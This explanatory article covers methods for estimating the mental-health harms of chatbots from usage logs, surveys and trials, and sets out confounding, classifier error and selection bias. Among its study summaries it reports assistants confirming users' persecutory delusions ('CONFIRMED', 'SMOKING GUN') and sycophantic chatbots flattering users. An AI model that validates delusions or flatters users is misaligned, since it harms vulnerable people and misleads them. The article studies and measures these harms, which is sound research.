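# Estimating the harms that deployed AI models cause from records of their use

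## What does it mean to say that an AI model caused a harm?

Estimating the harms of deployed AI models from records of their use is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened if something had been different. The companies that run chatbots keep usage logs, which record conversations along with their times, account details and the model version that replied. Researchers and health services hold surveys and medical records for some of the users. Almost everyone in these data used a chatbot for their own reasons, not because a researcher assigned them to, and those reasons may have a lot to do with how they fared afterwards.

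Much of the concern comes from individual cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports, about half of them first-hand and the rest second-hand. Of these, 83 describe a first episode of mental illness and 21 describe the worsening of an existing one. A health professional had seen only 55 of the 185 people. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) discusses media accounts of delusions and suicide alongside benefits that other users describe, including greater happiness and fewer suicidal thoughts. Two of its authors had seen similar cases in British clinics, in people with emerging psychosis and mania.

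These cases are good reason to investigate, but they do not show whether chatbots made people ill. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In a population of that size, many people will have a first psychotic episode in any given month, whatever software they use, and some people in distress will turn to a chatbot because it is cheap and available at night. A count of people who got worse is not evidence either way unless there is something to compare it with.

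### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Suppose a student uses a chatbot every day for three months and then scores 14 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher is worse. The causal effect of the chatbot on this student is the difference between 14 and the score the same student would have had at the same point without it. The chatbot did harm if that other score is 9 and helped if it is 18. Nobody can observe the other score, which is why, as *Extending the sufficient component cause model* notes, a causal effect can never be seen. The student's score from before the three months is a poor substitute, because exams or a break-up could have changed it anyway. Epidemiologists therefore look for other substitutes, usually the outcomes of other people.

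In the usual notation, Y(1) is a person's outcome with the exposure (here, daily chatbot use) and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. The average causal effect in a population is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over everyone in the population.

An intervention can harm some people even if its average effect is zero. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024), a standard textbook, describes a hypothetical family of twenty and lists whether each member would die with a heart transplant and without one. Ten would die if they all had the transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Similarly, a chatbot with no average effect on depression could be harming some users and helping others.

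The family also shows why simply comparing treated and untreated people gives the wrong answer here. Of the thirteen members who actually received a new heart, seven died (54%), against three of the seven who did not (43%). The operation looks dangerous, even though its average effect is zero, because the people who received hearts were sicker to begin with.

Random assignment deals with this. If a coin toss decides who uses the chatbot, the toss is unrelated to anyone's mood, job or family history, and to the score they would have with or without the chatbot. In a large enough trial, the two groups are therefore similar in these respects, and the group without the chatbot shows how the other group would have fared, on average, without it. Hernán and Robins illustrate this by supposing that the research assistants misread their instructions and treated the wrong group, in which case the result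 should be the same. The trial estimates the chatbot's average effect on the group but does not identify the individuals it harmed.

In records of ordinary use, people are not randomly assigned to use a model. A confounder is something that influences both the exposure and the outcome. For example, losing a job can give people more time to spend with a chatbot and also make them depressed. In reverse causation, the supposed outcome leads to the exposure, as when someone who is already low starts talking to a chatbot at night. Selection bias arises from who enters the data and who stays in them. If people stop using a chatbot once they fall seriously ill, the records of long-term users will make it look safer than it is. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured companion chatbot use and well-being at a single point in time, and it gives confounding and reverse causation as reasons why it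 cannot determine whether one affects the other.

### Compared with what?

Hernán and Robins write that "the causal effect of aspirin" is a meaningless phrase until someone states the contrast, for instance 150 mg by mouth every day for five years against no aspirin. The same is true of "the effect of AI." An estimand is the exact causal quantity a study tries to estimate, and it specifies the people, the exposure, the comparison and the time period. People use "the effect of AI" to mean at least four different comparisons.

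| Comparison | Who stands in for the unseen outcome | A decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot use against none | Similar people who do without | Whether to warn some groups off chatbots |
| One model version against another | Users of the other version | Whether to release or withdraw a version |
| One style of reply against another | Users who get the other style from the same model | How to train or instruct the model |
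| A safeguard against its absence | Users of the same model without the safeguard | Whether to keep the safeguard, or require it by law |

The answers can differ within a single experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and side with them. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, from a set of thirty that ranged from investing money to giving it away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making their final choice, they had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann then measured polarisation, the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned opposite ways. Compared with no chat, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.216 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the choices spread). The more sycophantic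 chatbot narrowed it by 0.033, too little to distinguish from zero.

The sycophantic chatbot did no detectable damage compared with no chatbot, but it left people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did. A company could reasonably conclude that it should avoid the sycophantic version, while a regulator would find no reason here to discourage chatbots. The chats lasted at most four minutes and concerned set tasks, so they are weak evidence about someone who confides in a model every evening for a year.

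Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came close to comparing any use with none. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty of them. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, while emotional state and broader well-being showed no significant difference. The estimate is narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only people who already used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. Taking a chatbot away from them may not have the equal and opposite effect of giving one to a newcomer, and the effect was larger among people who had held their accounts for longer. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16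 standard deviations, but only 76% of the fourteen-day group and 66% of the one-day group were still answering, so selection bias may have contributed to the increase.

The effect of a model's conversational style is harder to isolate than the effect of a model version. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot instructed to be uncivil. A therapist talking to it soon steers the exchange back to politeness, while an internet troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. Randomly assigning users to the uncivil chatbot gives a sound estimate of the instruction's effect, but not of the effect of incivility itself, because the users' own characters helped determine how much of it they met. The first estimate is enough for a company that only has to choose its instructions, but a psychologist who wants to know whether rudeness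 does damage needs a different study design.

The size of a safeguard's effect depends greatly on which people the estimand covers. Suppose that one user in a thousand ever triggers a rule that interrupts delusional conversations, and that the rule halves those users' risk of a hospital admission, from 2% to 1%. Across all users, the risk falls by one in 100,000, which few studies could detect.

A company choosing between two versions of its model needs to know how their effects differ among its own customers. It doesn't need to know whether those customers would be better off without a chatbot, since all its options include one. A health ministry considering a warning to teenagers has to compare chatbot use with whatever teenagers would otherwise do, and it has to do so for teenagers in general, many of whom are not customers of any chatbot company. The company and the ministry may also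 need different measures of the harm. In an example from Hernán and Robins, a harm strikes three people in a million with the exposure and one in a million without it. The risk has tripled, which should alarm an engineer looking for a faulty version. A ministry can plan for the excess of two people per million, which would be 1,800 people among 900 million users.

We cannot answer the ministry's question from logs alone, because they only cover people who use the model. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares this to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

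Some epidemiologists object to the demand for so much precision. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it would stop obesity from counting as a cause of death, since exercise and liposuction can lower the same person's weight with different effects on mortality. Emotional dependence on a chatbot raises the same difficulty, because a time limit, a cooler tone or a new friend might each reduce it, with different results. The objection is reasonable in research on why people fall ill, but it is weaker when someone must decide what to do about a product, because anyone who acts on dependence has to pick one of those means. Hernán and Robins also accept that some vagueness always remains. They ask only that experts agree it no longer matters, as experts agree that a study of running need not record whether people run clockwise round the park.

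### Personal and ambient exposure

Parikh and colleagues propose to study AI as epidemiologists study air pollution, distinguishing the concentration in a city's air from the amount a resident breathes in. Personal exposure to AI is direct and voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot for health advice. Ambient exposure is the AI that reaches people through the institutions and news feeds they share. For example, an insurer may use an algorithm to settle the claim of someone who has never used ChatGPT.

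People in the "none" group of an "any use against none" comparison therefore still live among AI systems. Comparing them with users estimates what personal use adds to that exposure, but misses whatever the systems do to both groups alike. To study ambient exposure, the researchers recommend comparing whole populations or using policy changes rather than following individual users. They acknowledge that the pollution analogy fails in some respects. AI helps people as well as harming them, moderate use may benefit the same people whom heavy use hurts, and scrolling through health videos that an algorithm picked involves both personal use and ambient exposure.

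They also argue that AI strains two assumptions behind most causal estimates. One is that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own exposure, and statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. The trial by Zhao and colleagues provides a clear example. In 7.7% of the written answers from the fourteen-day group, participants mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Those friends and colleagues had conversations they would not otherwise have had, and the trial did not measure how those conversations affected them.

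Interference changes what an estimate means even when the experiment is flawless. If a few hundred people give up chatbots while nearly everyone they know keeps using them, the trial estimates the effect of stopping while others continue. The effect could differ if everybody stopped, because friends might have more time for one another or might tire of the extra requests for help. A ministry considering a ban would need to know the effect of everybody stopping, which the trial does not estimate.

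Friends tend to use the same tools, so without random assignment the ordinary estimate mixes the effect of a person's own use with the effect of their friends' use. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) shows that the resulting bias depends on how strongly a person's own exposure predicts other people's exposure, and on how much other people's exposure affects the outcome. If a person's own use is unrelated to other people's use after adjusting for the measured characteristics, the ordinary estimate still measures the direct effect, meaning the effect of the person's own use. *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (2026) develops a way to estimate the direct effect and the spillover separately, but it requires a map of who is in contact with whom, which a chatbot's logs are unlikely to contain.

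The other assumption is that an exposure has only one version, or at least that all its versions have the same effect. A surgical treatment, for example, can vary with the surgeon. Hernán and Robins describe two randomised trials with identical patients and protocols but different death rates, because the experienced surgeons took the high-risk cases in only one of them. Parikh and colleagues raise the same problem for "daily use of a chatbot", which differs between users because the model adapts to what they write, and which changes with each update.

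An estimate that ignores model versions averages the effects of whichever versions people used. Suppose one version raises PHQ-9 scores by two points, its successor has no effect, and three quarters of the people in a study used the older one. The study will report a rise of 1.5 points, although neither version has that effect. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) argues that such averages can still have a causal meaning as long as the versions are at least well defined in principle. An average may therefore be enough to establish that at least one version did harm, but it is little help in deciding whether to withdraw the model now in use. *The Rise of AI Companions*, for example, uses data from November 2022 to January 2025 and warns that changes to the Character.AI platform during that period may have influenced its results.

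Adaptation to the user is less of a problem than updates. Fresh and Shin define the exposure as the rule by which a system turns a conversation so far into its next reply. On that definition, two users can have completely different conversations and the same exposure, provided the rule was the same for both. Updates break that condition, and shared memory or learning from earlier users can too. A provider can often correct for updates because its logs record which version replied, but a researcher can't if all they have is a survey answer saying that someone uses the system "daily".

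## What do usage logs record, and what do they miss?

A usage log contains conversations, their times, account details and the model version, and may include a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating from the user. Logs are therefore a much better record of exposure than people's memories of how often they talked to a chatbot last month. But logs don't directly record whether a user is depressed or has come to believe something false, so researchers have to infer such outcomes from what people write. Some account details are also inferred. For example, ChatGPT's mode for teenagers turns on when users give their age or when OpenAI's software estimates that they may be under 18, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技.

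### Turning conversations into data

Providers use language models to read conversations because there are millions of them, too many for people to read, and because users may not want a company's staff to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models.

Clio first extracts "facets" from each conversation. Some are counts, such as the number of turns, while a language model supplies others, such as the topic. Clio then converts each topic description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and groups conversations whose numbers are close. A model writes a title and summary for each group. To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models to leave out personal details, discards groups that come from too few accounts, and finally removes any summary that still contains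 private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but much weaker evidence that a model can recognise a user who is losing touch with reality. That judgement is harder, and for real users nobody has a set of correct answers to check it against.

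The privacy rules can also hide severe harms from researchers. They remove any group of conversations that comes from only a few accounts, and a severe harm may well affect only a few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic drops the minimum group size for its own safety investigations, in which a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

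### A worked case: Anthropic's disempowerment study

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They rated the form closest to psychosis and false belief, "reality distortion potential", on a four-level scale. The assistant gives accurate information and corrects mistakes at "none", lets minor errors pass at "mild", validates questionable beliefs at "moderate", and confirms delusions or makes up information at "severe". In one group of severe conversations, users claimed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and the assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

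The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one for three forms of disempowerment potential and four "amplifying factors", including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI.

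Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A company's overall rate could therefore fall simply because more programmers signed up.

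The ratings mostly describe what the assistant wrote, which the user may not have believed. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs, within the same conversation, that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound, since people may act on a false belief without coming back to report it. That is plausible, but it assumes that few of the flags are mistaken. The figure also doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the beliefs, since some users may already have held them.

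The validation of these rates was small, which limits how far they can be trusted. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on seven scales, making 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening step discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The confidence intervals around the published rates account for sampling error but not for these errors in rating and screening.

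### Why the trend has no known cause

Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period. It increased sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The study used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones.

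The researchers do not attribute the rise to the new models. It continued over several months instead of happening all at once when the models were released. Part of the rise came from a shift towards personal subjects, though the rates also rose within those subjects. Signs of vulnerability among users rose too, which could mean that people had become more willing to confide in Claude or that different people were leaving ratings.

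Better models could produce the same rise without making any conversation worse. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 20 are disempowering and 600 are complaints about failed tasks. If a more capable model cuts the complaints to 200, the total falls to 600 and the disempowering share rises from 2% to 3.3%, although there are still 20 such conversations. Sharma and colleagues list this kind of selection bias among the possible explanations, and they cannot rule it out with their data.

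In December 2025, about 62% of conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% Haiku 4.5 and 13% Opus 4.5. Comparing versions within a single week would avoid the problem of changes over time. But a person's subscription plan and task partly determine which version they use, so the people using each one may differ in ways that also affect how their conversations go.

### What OpenAI's weekly percentages mean

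In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave rates for three kinds of conversation.

| Signs in the text | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

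The technology newsletter Platformer applied the user percentages to the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at the time. It calculated that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania and that each of the other groups contained 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

These figures measure how often certain language appears in chats. Like a count of cases, they can't show on their own whether ChatGPT caused harm, because they come with no comparison. People already seeking help also seem more likely to bring their troubles to a chatbot. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice.

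A weekly prevalence also doesn't show how many people are newly affected. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis each week, the total after a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people every week. To study causes, researchers need to know when a person's signs first appeared and how that person used the model before then. OpenAI could work this out from its logs for people who kept the same account, but the published percentages don't show it.

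OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. At the rate it had estimated, 630,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in February 2026 would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but there is no good reason to assume the rate stayed the same. The figures OpenAI released in October 2026 are more about use than distress. Its *Signals individual data* covers what people do with ChatGPT up to September 2026, and only in accounts that individuals manage themselves. Geo News reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

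凤凰网科技 reports that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations that showed a reminder to take a break, the user paused or stopped within five minutes, and that OpenAI presented this as a sign that its safeguards work. The figure doesn't show how many would have stopped in those five minutes without a reminder. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random sample of conversations.

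### Why most flags for a rare condition can be wrong

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 630 of the 700 true cases, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. Only 39% of the 1,629 flags are correct.

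The flagged share of users is 0.163%, more than twice the true rate. With known error rates, a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, recovers the truth:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.00163 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 0.07%. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of specificity. If the real specificity were 99.85% and the analyst assumed 99.9%, the corrected rate would be about 0.126%, nearly double the true rate. An analyst would have to check many thousands of ordinary conversations by hand to tell those two specificities apart, far more than the 50 in Anthropic's validation. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones, but it does not give the sensitivity or specificity behind its percentages.

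### When classifier error blurs an effect and when it creates one

A comparison between two model versions can be valid despite a lot of classifier error, but only if the error is the same for both. The table extends the example to a new version of the model, again with a million users.

| | True cases | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 700 | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
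| New version doubles the true cases, classifier unchanged | 1,400 | 1,260 | 999 | 2,259 |
| New version has no effect, but false flags double | 700 | 630 | 1,999 | 2,629 |

In the second row, the new model does serious harm, but flags rise by only 39% because false flags dilute the difference. In the third row, the new model does no harm, yet flags rise by 61%. An analyst who looked only at the totals would think the model in the third row was more dangerous than the one in the second.

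The case in the third row could easily happen. If the new version asks more questions about feelings and uses more clinical vocabulary, users may say more about their feelings and describe an ordinary bad week in terms that sound like symptoms. A classifier that reads the whole conversation may also react to the model's own words. Conversely, if a colder model discourages users from confiding, the number of flags will fall even though the users feel just as bad.

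Safety classifiers also make more errors on some subjects than on others. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group that involved unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A new version of a model that attracts more role-players would change the number of flags for that reason alone.

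Similar problems arise when a model labels the exposure, such as whether a reply was sycophantic. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains why missed cases are harder to find than false alarms. The flagged group is small, so reading a sample of it soon reveals the false alarms, but the misses are scattered among all the unflagged items. In the paper's example, 13% of items actually have the feature and the classifier misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 items would contain only about 18 misses, and the correction depends entirely on them.

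Researchers usually have people label a subset of the conversations, then use those labels to correct the rest. Analysing the hand-labelled subset alone gives a sound but imprecise answer, according to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026). Researchers can get a more precise answer by combining the subset with the model's labels for the full data. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Their validity depends on how researchers drew the subset, not on assumptions about the model's errors. Researchers can oversample the kinds of conversation where they expect the model to miss cases, provided they know the probability with which they selected each conversation.

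The hand-labelled subset has to come from the same population as the main data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that error rates from a convenience sample can make even the Rogan–Gladen correction wrong. The Anthropic study has this weakness because it validated its classifiers on conversations that users had rated and then applied them to general traffic. A comparison of two versions also needs a separate subset for each, since a pooled subset could miss the difference that produced the third row of the table.

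Where hand labels are scarce, researchers can at least test how sensitive a result is to labelling errors. *RAW* (2026), a study of how people react when a chatbot refuses a request, repeated its main analysis with labels from an independent classifier and found the same overall pattern. It also calculated how much mislabelling related to the outcome would reverse each result. Neither check helps if the definition behind the labels is faulty. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) found in simulations that an incomplete definition biases the results even when the model applies it almost perfectly. For instance, if a definition of delusion doesn't exclude fiction, a classifier that applies it perfectly will still label novelists as delusional.

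### The people and outcomes that logs leave out

Usage logs leave out people who don't use AI, and these people differ from users in ways that matter for health. In a US survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Education is also related to depression and physical illness, so even a researcher with health data on non-users could not estimate AI's harms simply by comparing them with users.

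A provider's logs also cover only its own product. Someone who uses ChatGPT for homework and a companion app for late-night conversation will look like a light, untroubled user in OpenAI's records. The Anthropic study captured even less about each user, because it rated each conversation separately and did not follow users across conversations.

A bigger problem is that logs don't show why people leave. When an account becomes inactive, its owner may have lost interest, switched to another chatbot, been hospitalized or died. These cases look the same in a log, so an analyst cannot tell how much the departures make the chatbot look safer than it is. Logs record diagnoses and deaths only if someone mentions them.

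### Filling the gaps

Researchers can ask users to fill in questionnaires and, with their consent, link the answers to their logs, as teams at OpenAI and MIT did in 2025. This gives a proper outcome measure, such as a PHQ-9 depression score. The weakness is non-response. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, cite earlier research in which people who were more depressed at the start dropped out sooner, and people who didn't improve stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who did. The remaining answers therefore made recovery look more common than it was.

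Tieleman and colleagues tried to estimate depression scores from chats instead of a questionnaire. They took 3,953 users of Ash, an AI mental health app, who had completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire before their first conversation, and trained a model to predict their scores from their first week of chat. On 422 users not used in training, its predictions were off by 4 points on average and had a correlation of 0.67 with the true scores (1 would be perfect). The model separated people above and below the usual cut-off for depression well, but it overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones. It put only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms in the right category.

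That pattern can make effects look smaller than they are. If predicted scores move only half as far as real ones, a chatbot that raises depression scores by two points will appear to raise them by one. A more basic problem is that the outcome is measured from the same conversations whose effect is being studied, so a change in the chatbot's style can change the predicted score without changing anyone's mood. Predictions like these could help a clinician notice that a patient is getting worse, but a questionnaire filled in outside the chat is a safer way to compare two chatbots.

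Health records include diagnoses, admissions and deaths, which neither of these sources can supply, and they cover people who have stopped using the product. They seldom show who used which chatbot. A hospital can search its notes for mentions of AI. Dolan reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (2026) that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases found this way at one medical centre were first episodes. But such a search finds only the patients whose clinicians wrote down their AI use. Linking health records to usage logs would solve this, if companies and health services agreed and users consented.

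Researchers can collect donated chats without a company's cooperation. Volunteers download their chat histories, often from several chatbots, and share them along with answers to a survey. The volunteers are unlikely to be typical, and they may hold back the conversations that embarrass them most. The source of the chats can also matter in existing public collections. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and more conversations in which people were testing the model's limits in LMSYS. A researcher who used either collection to study emotional dependence would be studying an unusual set of users.

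For the health ministry that wants to compare chatbot use with none, the best design would recruit people from the general population instead of from one product's users. Researchers would ask them about all the chatbots they use and get permission to follow their health records whether or not they keep using chatbots. The study would have to be large. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a study that enrolled 10,000 ChatGPT users would include about seven who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

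## Why is it misleading to compare heavy users with light users?

Even with accurate logs and a medical record for every user, a comparison of heavy and light users can make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and no effect on anyone's mood. One in ten users has been depressed in the past. Heavy users make up 40% of this group, perhaps because they sleep badly or want someone to talk to, and 10% of everyone else. Over the next year, 20% of the people with past depression and 2% of the others have an episode of depression, however much they use the chatbot.

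| | Heavy users | New episodes | Light users | New episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past depression | 40,000 | 8,000 (20%) | 60,000 | 12,000 (20%) |
| No past depression | 90,000 | 1,800 (2%) | 810,000 | 16,200 (2%) |
| Everyone | 130,000 | 9,800 (7.5%) | 870,000 | 28,200 (3.2%) |

Heavy users have new episodes at 2.3 times the rate of light users because 31% of heavy users have a history of depression, compared with 7% of light users. More data would not correct for this difference, so even with a hundred million users the ratio would still be 2.3, and the analyst would be more confident in it.

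The false effect disappears when the analyst compares heavy and light users within each row, because their rates are the same. To combine the rows, the analyst can calculate what the rate would be if the whole population used the chatbot heavily: 10% × 20% + 90% × 2% = 3.8%. The rate for light use is also 3.8%, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

Adjustment works only for confounders that someone has measured well. Suppose half of the people with past depression never told a doctor, so their records look like those of people who were never depressed. Among people with no recorded history, heavy users now have a rate of 5.3% and light users 2.6%. After adjustment for recorded history, the overall ratio is still 1.7. An analyst who saw the ratio fall from 2.3 to 1.7 might well conclude that the adjustment had fully accounted for past depression and that the chatbot caused the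 remaining difference.

### What three surveys found

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, January 2026) surveyed 20,847 people about how often they used AI and gave them the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Among daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjusting for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside, the study found that daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). Daily users' odds of at least moderate depression were 1.29 times those of everyone else.

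The association did not change when the researchers also adjusted for social media use. But social media use was not correlated with AI use in this sample, so it could not have been a confounder, and adjusting for it does not show whether loneliness or past illness confounded the association. Perlis and colleagues say that their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI, or with neither causing the other. They also say that they cannot exclude confounding by existing psychiatric diagnoses.

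If people with a diagnosis score 6 points higher on the PHQ-9 than otherwise similar people, diagnoses alone would explain the whole gap only if they were 18 percentage points more common among daily users than among non-users (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). That is a large imbalance for a single confounder, but insomnia, loneliness, a recent job loss and reverse causation could each explain part of the gap. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), by the same team, found no association between AI use and later depressive symptoms.

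The study also relied on people's own reports of how much they used AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use* (2026), the psychologist Chris Ferguson pointed out that people with depression tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which would create an association between AI use and depression even if they used AI no more than anyone else. Usage logs would remove this error, but not confounding.

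Personal use was associated with higher depression scores, while use for work or school was not. *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms* (Lee, 2026), a commentary on the survey, suggests that people who are already distressed may choose AI for personal purposes because it demands less of them than other people do. Employers and teachers have more say over use for work or school, so that use should depend less on a person's mood. The pattern fits Lee's explanation, but it would also appear if only personal conversations were harmful.

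*Beyond Frequency* (2026), a survey of Chinese university students, makes it harder to attribute differences between heavy and light users to AI use. Overall frequency of use had no association with depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the association with programming was a little larger. It seems more likely that students who program differ from their classmates than that using AI for programming is worse for them than using it for chat or companionship.

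*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *The Rise of AI Companions*) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the companion platform Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. People who used it more intensively reported higher well-being, while the 11.8% who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. Neither result shows how the platform affected people. Anyone who tried it, felt worse and left within a month was not eligible for the survey.

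### What a correction for selective donation can do

Zhang and colleagues also collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of their participants, who each received an extra $20. Participants were more likely to donate their chats if they were unhappier, single, or more willing to confide in a chatbot. Donors are described as heavier users in the text of the study's supplement, but its table shows that intensive users were less likely to donate.

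To correct for this, the study used a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's probability of donating and then adjusts the well-being results for unmeasured reasons to donate that might also affect well-being. In principle, this accounts for causes that ordinary adjustment misses, but it assumes that those unmeasured causes follow a bell-shaped distribution.

The method is much more trustworthy when something affects donation but has no connection with well-being, such as a payment that researchers vary at random. Zhang and colleagues had no such variable. They predicted donation from time on the platform, gender, age and relationship status, all of which also appear in their main equation for well-being, so the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption of a bell-shaped distribution. Since all 1,131 people completed the survey, a useful check would be to repeat the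 survey-only analysis on the 237 donors and compare the result with the full sample's.

Even a perfect correction for who donated chats could not recover the conversations that donors withheld or redacted. In the chats they shared, companionship use was associated with lower well-being, as it was in the survey.

### Heavy users differ from the start

If using a chatbot made heavy users different, they should start out much like everyone else and become different over time. Researchers can test this for anything that logs record. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that they could follow most people from their first conversation, and grouped users by how many days they were active.

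The heaviest users wrote more complex messages, did more professional work and completed more tasks, and they already differed from light users in their early conversations. After that, the complexity of an individual's messages rose by only 6–10% and their rate of completed tasks by at most 2%, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Attributing the difference between the two groups at the end of the period to the chatbot would therefore have been wrong for almost all of that difference.

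This is direct evidence of selection, but it concerns tasks and language. The pattern could differ for mood, and a small average change can hide individuals changing in opposite directions. The study also helps explain why trends in logs are hard to interpret. Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Newcomers could account for some of the rise in disempowering conversations that Sharma and colleagues found at Anthropic.

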